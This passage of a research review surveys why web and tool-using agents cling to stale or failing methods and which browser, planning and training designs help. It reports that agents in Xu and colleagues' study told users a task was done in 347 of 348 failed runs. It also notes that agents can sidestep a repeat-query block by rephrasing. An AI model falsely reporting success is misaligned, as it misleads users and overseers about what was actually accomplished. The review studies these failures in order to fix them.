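Agents in Ye's test got a failure signal, but Xu and colleagues studied changes that produce none. Their agents used a simple calendar, task list and mail service, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants is called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If an agent uses the wrong name, the calendar accepts the request and stores an event with no participants.

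Agents in two groups successfully completed one task, then did a similar one on either the same version or the other version. A third group had no earlier task. The table shows the success rates of six models, several of them small or fast, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

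Agents did worse with out-of-date experience of a tool than with no experience. Even when the tool's definition listed the new field name, they succeeded only 49% of the time. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, agents told the user that the task was done.

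Most of this is stale habit rather than fixation in the strict sense, since the agents saw no sign of failure. In one variation, though, the service returned the stored record after every request. Success rose from 45% to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures the agent didn't correct a mistake that the record showed.

A remembered web address can also fail without an obvious sign, for instance when the page still loads but shows an old figure. Xu and colleagues didn't test knowledge from training, so their results show only that agents tend not to check a method they have reason to trust.

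### Running out of other ideas

An agent may also stay with a failed approach because it can't think of another. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek et al., 2026) tested this with text games that resemble escape rooms. In one game, the agent has to deal with a beehive. It can put on protection and remove the nest, calm the bees with smoke, call an expert whose number is on a flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree. The agent gets four attempts, and the game blocks each solution once the agent has used it.

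People found 79.9% of the 56 possible solutions on average. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 53.6%, GPT-5.4 found 48.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini found 16.1%. When one approach stopped working, models tended to try the same approach with another object. A browser agent does something similar when it replaces one guessed address with another. Memory may explain part of the gap between models and people, because the agents could see only their last ten steps and may have forgotten what they had tried.

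Agents also persist with failing approaches on longer tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents fixed bugs and reran experiments, but neither abandoned a failing approach and started again, even though the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. They mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Their possible explanations include a lack of creativity and functional fixedness, which is difficulty seeing new uses for familiar things.

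Newer models may be better at changing course in some settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well agents explore and solve unfamiliar environments. That would be hard to do while repeating failed actions. But exploring a new environment is different from dropping a method that used to work, and there are no published results for GPT-6 Astra on the tests by Ye or by Xu and colleagues.

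### What causes it?

The best-supported cause is that agents treat earlier actions in the context as examples. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, success with out-of-date experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. The researchers also replaced the agent's own history with one they wrote, in which the agent checks the stored record after making its request. Agents then checked their work in 84% of runs, up from 30%, and success rose to 88%. When the written history left out the check, success was 58%. The models and final tasks stayed the same, so the text of the history must have caused the difference.

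Those earlier actions had succeeded, whereas the agent that kept opening homepage.com was repeating a failure. Failures may also act as examples. A 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that models make more errors after seeing their own errors.

It is less clear whether agents persist because they make poor use of error messages. Ye replaced the bare failure signal with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, and this barely changed the accuracy of either model tested, though there were only four such runs with DeepSeek and five with GPT-5.5. By contrast, when agents in the study by Xu and colleagues made an outdated request and then chose to look at the stored record, they fixed the mistake in 94 of 97 runs. The stored record may have helped more because it shows what to correct, while the "unavailable" message gives no alternative. Error pages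 in a browser are usually more like the "unavailable" message.

Some models can act on a bare failure signal if their instructions tell them how. Ye added a prompt to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded and to switch groups as soon as one failed. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. This suggests that both models could already detect the failures but didn't treat them as a reason to switch. MiMo and Gemini hardly improved. The prompt nearly states the best strategy for the test, so the results don't show that these models would switch sensibly elsewhere.

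Training could also lead models to favour familiar approaches. A model rewarded whenever a certain approach produces a correct answer will tend to use it again, even on tasks where it no longer works. Ye found that DeepSeek, MiMo and GPT-5.5 each kept their characteristic behaviour in a second scaffold, so the cause lies at least partly in the models. But none of these studies varied the training, and the models differ in many other ways, so the studies can't show that training is the cause.

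Step limits probably don't cause fixation, but they make it more harmful. In another example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent finds the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but repeatedly leaves for the video games page instead of reporting it, until it reaches the limit of 60 steps. With a higher limit, it would probably have kept doing this. The research agents weren't short of resources, as both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unused.

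### When does persistence pay?

Trying again is often sensible, because some failures are temporary. Suppose a page fails to load. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the fault is temporary, and $r$ the chance that a retry works if it is. After $n$ failed retries, the chance that the next one works is

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)^n\,r}{\pi(1-r)^n + 1 - \pi}.$$

With invented values of $\pi = 0.5$ and $r = 0.6$, the first retry has a 30% chance of working, the second 17%, the third 8% and the fourth 4%. If a search takes three steps and succeeds 60% of the time, it averages about 20% per step, so the agent should retry once and then search. With these values, fixation begins at the second retry, although a slower search or a less reliable network would change where it begins.

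Persistence can also look better than it is when the original conditions return. In Ye's second scaffold, DeepSeek missed the working tools on 72% of requests after the first change and 75% after the second. When the original tools started working again, it never missed them. An agent that ignored every change would have produced much the same result.

Agents can also give up too early. One of the two research agents planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on experiments too small to rule them out, then spent days refining weaker ones. Telling such an agent to change course sooner could make it abandon ambitious ideas even earlier.

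Persisting with a method does less harm when each attempt is different, as when coding agents guessed addresses in Mintlify's documentation. But under a limit of 30 tool calls, like the one in *GISA*, trying seven dead addresses would use almost a quarter of the calls.

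## Which designs keep the benefit of a browser without the loss?

The best-tested fix is to give the agent only a few browser actions and return only the parts of each page relevant to its goal. Together, these changes raised one model's score on GAIA from 46.6% to 73.8%. Planning tools, backtracking and automatic changes of direction have mostly produced smaller gains. Some developers stop their agents from opening URLs from memory, but nobody seems to have measured whether this improves the answers.

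### Answers behind a website's filters

Removing the browser would avoid the loss, but some answers appear only after a visitor sets a website's filters correctly. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 such tasks. Each asks for a table of facts from one of 12 groups of public data sources, such as a US database of consumer complaints or a catalogue of the world's reptiles. The task doesn't name the website, so the agent also has to find it.

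In the team's notation, $V(W,s)$ is what website $W$ shows in state $s$, meaning a particular combination of filters, dates and views. The default state $s_0$ doesn't show the evidence $E$, and the agent must find a series of states that together reveal it:

$$E \not\subseteq V(W,s_0), \qquad E \subseteq \bigcup_{t=1}^{k} V(W,s_t).$$

The agent often has to choose its next setting based on what it sees in the current state, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. One task depended on the 585 complaints that match "medical OR doctor". Gemini 3.1 Pro searched for "medical bills OR doctors" instead and got 2,311 complaints. It completed the rest of the analysis on the wrong set and scored zero.

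GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 66.2% on individual table items but only 43.4% on complete rows. Across all 11 systems, the average item score was 63.1% on scholarly archives and 34.3% on official statistics, where the place, period, population and table may all have to match.

The team read 176 runs by eight agents and took the main cause of each of the 156 failures to be the earliest mistake the agent did not recover from.

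| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Looked at the wrong part of the data, such as the wrong places or dates | 37.2% |
| Used the wrong definition or criterion | 27.6% |
| Replaced the task with an easier one | 10.3% |
| Made a mistake in assembling the final table | 10.3% |
| Misread a page | 7.7% |
| Failed to connect evidence from different steps | 7.1% |

The team concludes that agents have more trouble configuring a website than finding it. That is probably right, but the list has no separate category for agents that never used the right website properly. In one run counted in the top row, Seed 2.0 Pro skipped the reptile catalogue's own search and picked species from general search results. The runs cover only 22 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could shift these percentages a lot.

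Relying on memory seems to have caused at least one of the failures. Claude Opus 4.7 had to search an archive exhaustively for papers from late 2020 on vision transformers, a type of model that processes images. It gave the job to a second agent along with a list of "well-known early Vision Transformer papers", presumably from memory. The list was missing two of the papers in the correct answer.

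These results show that such tasks are hard for search agents, but they don't show that a browser would help. The eight agents had tools only for searching, fetching pages and reading PDFs, so they could usually set a filter only by writing it into the URL. The team deliberately left out dedicated browser agents. OpenAI Deep Research, which probably runs a browser in the background, scored 54.2% on items and 41.5% on complete rows, but it also uses a different model from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of a browser.

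### Fewer actions and shorter pages

NestBrowse, the system in *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking*, keeps the actions needed to use such websites and drops most of the others. The agent can search Google, visit a URL, click an element and fill in a field. It can't scroll or search within a page, because the team sees these actions only as ways to control how much text the model reads at once.

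In NestBrowse, the agent states what it wants to find each time it opens a page. A model then reads the page one segment at a time and copies out anything relevant to that goal. Only the copied material enters the agent's history. Otherwise, a few full pages could fill the context, because a single page can exceed 64,000 tokens and some exceed a million.

The team tested each change separately with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 103 text-only GAIA questions and the 100 questions of XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese benchmark for difficult searches.

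| Design | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain browser | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Fewer actions | 55.3% | 40.0% |
| Goal-directed page extraction | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Both | 73.8% | 71.0% |

Extraction helped more than shortening the list of actions. Shortening the list by itself added nine correct answers on GAIA, which could be chance, and none on XBench. When the agent already had extraction, shortening the list added 14 correct answers on GAIA and 10 on XBench. This may be because choosing the right action matters little when the agent loses track of what it has read.

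This is good evidence that page handling can cause a large loss, at least for some models. It fits the OPPO team's finding that a browser with page-up and page-down did worse than a basic one. But when Kim and colleagues added a browser to GPT-5.6-Luna, its input became much longer and its WideSearch score did not fall, so newer models may gain less from extraction.

The 27-point gain on GAIA also came without any restriction on direct navigation. NestBrowse's visit action accepts an address, so the model could still open one from memory. Opening addresses from memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the plain browser's low score, unless the new design also made the model guess addresses less often.

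The experiment didn't include an agent with only search and page fetching, so it can't show whether the improved browser beats a search agent. The closest comparison is with WebSailor-V2, a search agent of the same size, whose training questions the NestBrowse team also used. The trained 30-billion-parameter NestBrowse model scored 31.6% on BrowseComp and 75.7% on GAIA, while WebSailor-V2 without reinforcement learning scored 24.4% and 66.0%. But *REDSearcher* lists the full WebSailor-V2 at 35.3% and 74.1%, so better training can make up for the lack of a browser on these benchmarks.

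Even with extraction, a model still has to read every segment of the pages. A smaller model may not do this job well enough. On 100 BrowseComp questions, the same agent scored 35% when the 30-billion-parameter model extracted the material and 24% when a 4-billion-parameter model did.

Extraction could also omit a warning that the goal didn't cover. An agent that extracts only the length of resurfaced road from a page might miss a note that the figure is provisional. The goal should therefore include the date and status of a figure as well as its value.

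### Planning tools and blocked repeats

Zhang and colleagues, whose browser agent mostly beat plain search, added a set of tools called Q+ to make that agent search more deliberately. One tool writes follow-up queries, another chooses one and runs it, a third copies out relevant details from a long page, and a fourth assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. Apart from the search itself, the tools bring in no new information and mainly make the model write down its plans and findings.

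Q+ keeps one list of queries waiting to run and another of queries already run. If the agent tries to repeat a query, it gets an error. The table shows how Q+ changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench | +8.0 | +12.0 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | +4.4 | +5.6 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| FRAMES | +5.7 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +1.3 |
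| SimpleQA-Verified | +1.5 | +2.3 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Average, weighted by number of questions | +3.8 | +3.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

The gains for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 are modest but fairly convincing because they appear on all four benchmarks. The XBench gains look large partly because that test has only 100 questions. Q+ also used about 1.4 times as many tokens.

GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning switched off, so Q+ may have helped mostly by letting it reason. MiniMax M2.5, which already reasoned before acting, gained much less. If that is why Q+ helped, a recent model with reasoning switched on may not need these tools.

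The comparison adds all the tools at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from blocking repeated queries. An agent can also get around the block by rephrasing a query, as agents often did after failed searches in *LiveBrowseComp*. The block covers only queries, but a similar rule for addresses could allow one retry, in case the fault is temporary, and then return an error. That rule would have stopped the shopping agent from opening homepage.com a third time.

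### A way back from dead ends

An agent that recognises a dead end also needs a way back to an earlier page. *See and Remember* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes V-GEMS, an agent that keeps a stack of addresses. When V-GEMS follows a link, it puts the current address on top of the stack. If the new page is missing or clearly irrelevant, it takes the top address off and returns to it, and can then try another branch of the site.

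V-GEMS also has a counter for tasks such as finding five papers, and it can use a model that reads screenshots when a page's text isn't enough. The team tested all combinations of these three parts on 680 questions about live websites. Without any of them, the agent scored 0.50 on average.

| | Without the stack | With the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Text and screenshots | 0.62 | 0.64 |

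The stack helped much more when the agent had only the page's text and no screenshots. An agent with screenshots may make fewer mistakes and so need to go back less often, although the team didn't test this. With text alone, the largest gain was on websites about games, where the score rose from 0.32 to 0.51.

Each run began at the home page of the right website, so the test provides little evidence about addresses the agent remembers. If a browser agent starts at an empty tab and opens a dead address from memory, the stack contains no useful page to return to. The scaffold would need to provide one by putting a page of search results at the bottom of the stack. The agent would also have to recognise the failure, which it might not do if an outdated page loaded normally.

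RIVO, a system by Li and colleagues, tries to detect a failing search before the agent reaches a clear dead end. After each search, it gets a provisional answer from the model and measures the average probability the model assigns to the words in that answer. If the average exceeds 95%, the agent stops searching.

If the model is less confident, RIVO checks the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input affects the output. If attention has become more concentrated since the first search, the agent verifies its answer. If it hasn't, and the newest results receive less attention than the previous ones, RIVO makes the agent change direction. Otherwise the agent continues, unless a small model trained on 26,351 steps from earlier runs predicts that the agent should change direction.

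To change direction, the small model adjusts the probabilities of some words the main model could write next. The main model uses these adjusted probabilities to write a hint, which it then turns into a new query. Its weights do not change.

The team tested RIVO on BrowseComp-Plus and on 359 questions from its own collection, BrowseCore.

| Benchmark and model | Original agent | Best rival method | RIVO |
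|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, LiteResearcher-4B | 32.3% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Marco-DeepResearch-8B | 31.7% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| BrowseCore, LiteResearcher-4B | 53.5% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| BrowseCore, Marco-DeepResearch-8B | 48.8% | 52.0% | 52.4% |

RIVO helped in all four cases, but with the larger model it barely beat the best competing method. The 59.3% may also be slightly too high, because it is the best result from the nine threshold combinations that the team compared.

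It's unclear which parts of RIVO matter. On BrowseCore, LiteResearcher-4B scored 56.8% without the adjusted probabilities, 53.6% without the prediction of when to change direction, and 55.7% without either. Removing only the prediction lowered the score more than removing both, which suggests that the parts depend on each other or that differences of a few points are mostly noise.

RIVO was tested on search agents with a fixed document collection, so its value for browser agents is unknown. It also needs access to the model's attention and output probabilities, which most commercial services don't fully provide. A plain instruction may be better to try first. Ye's prompt to switch tools after a failure helped two of the four models a lot, but switching was nearly the best possible strategy in that test.

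### Search results that guide the next step

An agent has less reason to guess a web address if its search results already show where the answer is. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested how much the content of search results matters by running one GPT-5.4 agent on 100 difficult questions with three commercial search services. The instructions and the tool for opening pages stayed the same.

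| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with enough evidence in the results | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Tokens per question | 59,627 | 54,156 | 57,979 |

Brave's results contained enough evidence for nearly twice as many questions, and the agent opened pages less often with them. But Brave's results were much longer, so the agent didn't save tokens. It also didn't answer more questions correctly, though with only 100 questions, a difference in accuracy of up to about nine points could have gone unnoticed.

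With each service, the agent gave more than 50 wrong answers even though the text it had received contained the words of the correct answer. One question asked how many seasons the singer Blake Shelton had won on a television show between 2015 and 2023. One snippet listed the five seasons he won in that period, but others gave his overall total of nine. The agent answered nine without opening a page.

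Better results could still help an agent that uses them well. For 44 of the 100 questions, at least one service led to a correct answer, compared with 26 for the best single service. To reach 44, an agent would have to know in advance which service to use for each question, or which answer to believe. Some of the difference may also be luck, since a second run with the same service might solve different questions.

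### Rules against remembered addresses

Selvam and Ghosh's agent could open only pages from its earlier search results, which ruled out direct navigation. Anthropic's fetch tool has a similar restriction for security. Neither Selvam and Ghosh nor Anthropic has published a comparison of the same agent with and without the restriction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

When the model remembers an address correctly, this rule adds at least one search to bring the address into view. The rule can be a bigger problem on websites with filters. A search agent without a browser often has to write its own filters into an address, so a strict rule would make many SGR-Bench tasks impossible. A browser agent could set the filters by clicking, but this can take many more steps, as in the case from Mostafa and Saha. A compromise would be to let the agent change the filters in an address it has already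 seen but not invent a new page, though this wouldn't stop it from making up filters.

*BaRA* (2026) uses a related rule in an agent that collects text, images and videos from a single website. The program takes links from the page instead of having the model write them, and checks that each link works before adding it to the list of pages to visit. This suits a crawler that starts from a known address but doesn't help an agent find the right website.

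A check for dead links could also work without a ban. The scaffold would test any address the model wrote and open it only if it works. When the model remembers the address correctly, this adds one quick request. Rao and colleagues note that an "access forbidden" reply often means only that a site blocks automated visitors, so the check shouldn't treat it as a dead page. The check also wouldn't catch an outdated figure on a working page.

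Searching first is a softer rule, which still lets the agent use a remembered address later. Suppose that opening an address takes one step and works with probability $p$, and that a search takes $c$ steps and always works. Guessing first takes $1 + (1-p)c$ steps on average, so searching first costs an extra

$$pc - 1$$

steps. The numbers here are invented. For a well-known homepage with $p = 0.95$, the rule costs 0.9 steps if a search takes two steps. For a report deep inside a website with $p = 0.2$, it saves 0.6 steps. In an agent that has to operate a search engine by hand, a search might take four steps, and the rule would then cost 2.8 steps on the homepage. The rule therefore works best in a browser agent with a separate search tool.

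Models seem likely to follow such a rule, as they mostly did in the trivia test by Anupam and colleagues, but its effect on accuracy is unknown. GPT-5 scored low on *VeriWeb* even though OWL banned guessed addresses. General instructions about tools can also backfire, as when the note from Paturi and colleagues led GPT-OSS 20B to skip needed tools more often.

Another option is to split the work between two agents. *EvoMAS* (2026) uses one agent to search the web and another to operate pages. If a task goes to the search agent, that agent can't open a web address from memory because it has no browser. Its instructions also forbid it to repeat a query.

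Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that dividing tasks between a search agent and a browser agent helps only if few tasks go to the wrong agent. Their search agent beat the combined agent by an average of 2.4 points on three lookup benchmarks, but scored 31.4 points lower on tasks that require operating a website. If both kinds of task are equally common and every lookup goes to the search agent, dividing the tasks gives a higher average score than using the combined agent only if fewer than about 8% of the operating tasks also go to the search agent. This assumes that the misrouted tasks are typical and that the browser agent does as well as the combined agent on the rest.

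When a task needs both agents, there is also a risk that the first agent will lose a requirement when it explains the task to the second. In the SGR-Bench example above, Claude Opus 4.7 lost the requirement for an exhaustive search this way. Five of the model's 18 failures happened because it replaced the task with an easier one, which the SGR-Bench paper links to its habit of delegating.

Mintlify's link to a list of real pages is the only method of reducing guessed addresses that has had a controlled test. The model can still use an address from memory, so the link has almost no downside when the model remembers correctly. But it barely changed accuracy, and a website's owner has to add it.

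### Training agents to find evidence

Training could change the habit itself, without a rule that also blocks correct guesses. *REDSearcher* does this mainly through its choice of practice questions. The team discarded questions that a model could answer without tools, then those whose answer didn't appear in the top 50 search results. Of the rest, the team kept only questions that a strong agent had answered correctly at least once with tools. A model can rarely earn a reward on these questions from memory alone.

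The reward itself doesn't depend on evidence. The model attempts each question several times and gets $r = 1$ for a correct final answer and $r = 0$ otherwise. Training then strengthens the behaviour in each attempt $k$ according to

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A run that finds the answer on a page and a run that guesses it from memory get exactly the same credit.

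This stage of training raised the average score on four benchmarks from 47.4% to 51.3%, and the score on BrowseComp from 39.4% to 42.1%. The average number of tool calls fell from 100.6 to 90.1, so the model didn't improve just by searching more.

The disguised addresses in *REDSearcher*'s simulated web come closest to training against direct navigation. For each page, a language model identifies the subject and picks a made-up address from templates for that subject. An agent that typed a page's real Wikipedia address would presumably find nothing there. On the real web, the same training might make the agent less likely to use Wikipedia addresses it remembers correctly. The paper doesn't report how often the model opened remembered addresses before or after training.

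*REDSearcher* and NestBrowse also learned from other agents' examples. *REDSearcher* dropped runs with many failed actions, and NestBrowse dropped runs with calls that couldn't work. This filtering should discourage agents from inventing addresses, but it may also remove examples of an agent recovering from a dead page, which a browser agent needs to learn to do.

NestBrowse trains on evidence more directly. Its training gives equal weight to teaching the model which action to take and teaching it to copy out the relevant parts of a page. But the team selected the example runs by whether the final answer was correct, not by whether the pages supported it.

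A reward could require both. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a suitable check, although it uses it to test agents rather than train them. The evaluation program downloads the page at every address the agent opened and determines whether the information in the agent's document could have come from those pages. A model trained with this check would get no reward for a correct answer recited from memory. It would also have to look up facts it could already recall, which encourages the overuse of tools. It could still open addresses from memory, because the check accepts any website that contains the information.

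It is unclear whether the gains from training hold on recent facts. None of *REDSearcher*'s four main benchmarks (BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, GAIA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions) focuses on recent events. On LiveVQA, a 2025 benchmark of current visual knowledge, a separate version of *REDSearcher* that can process images scored 78.5% before reinforcement learning and only 0.8 points higher after it. A better test would use questions like those in LiveBrowseComp, which models can hardly ever answer from memory, and compare the model's scores before and after this training.
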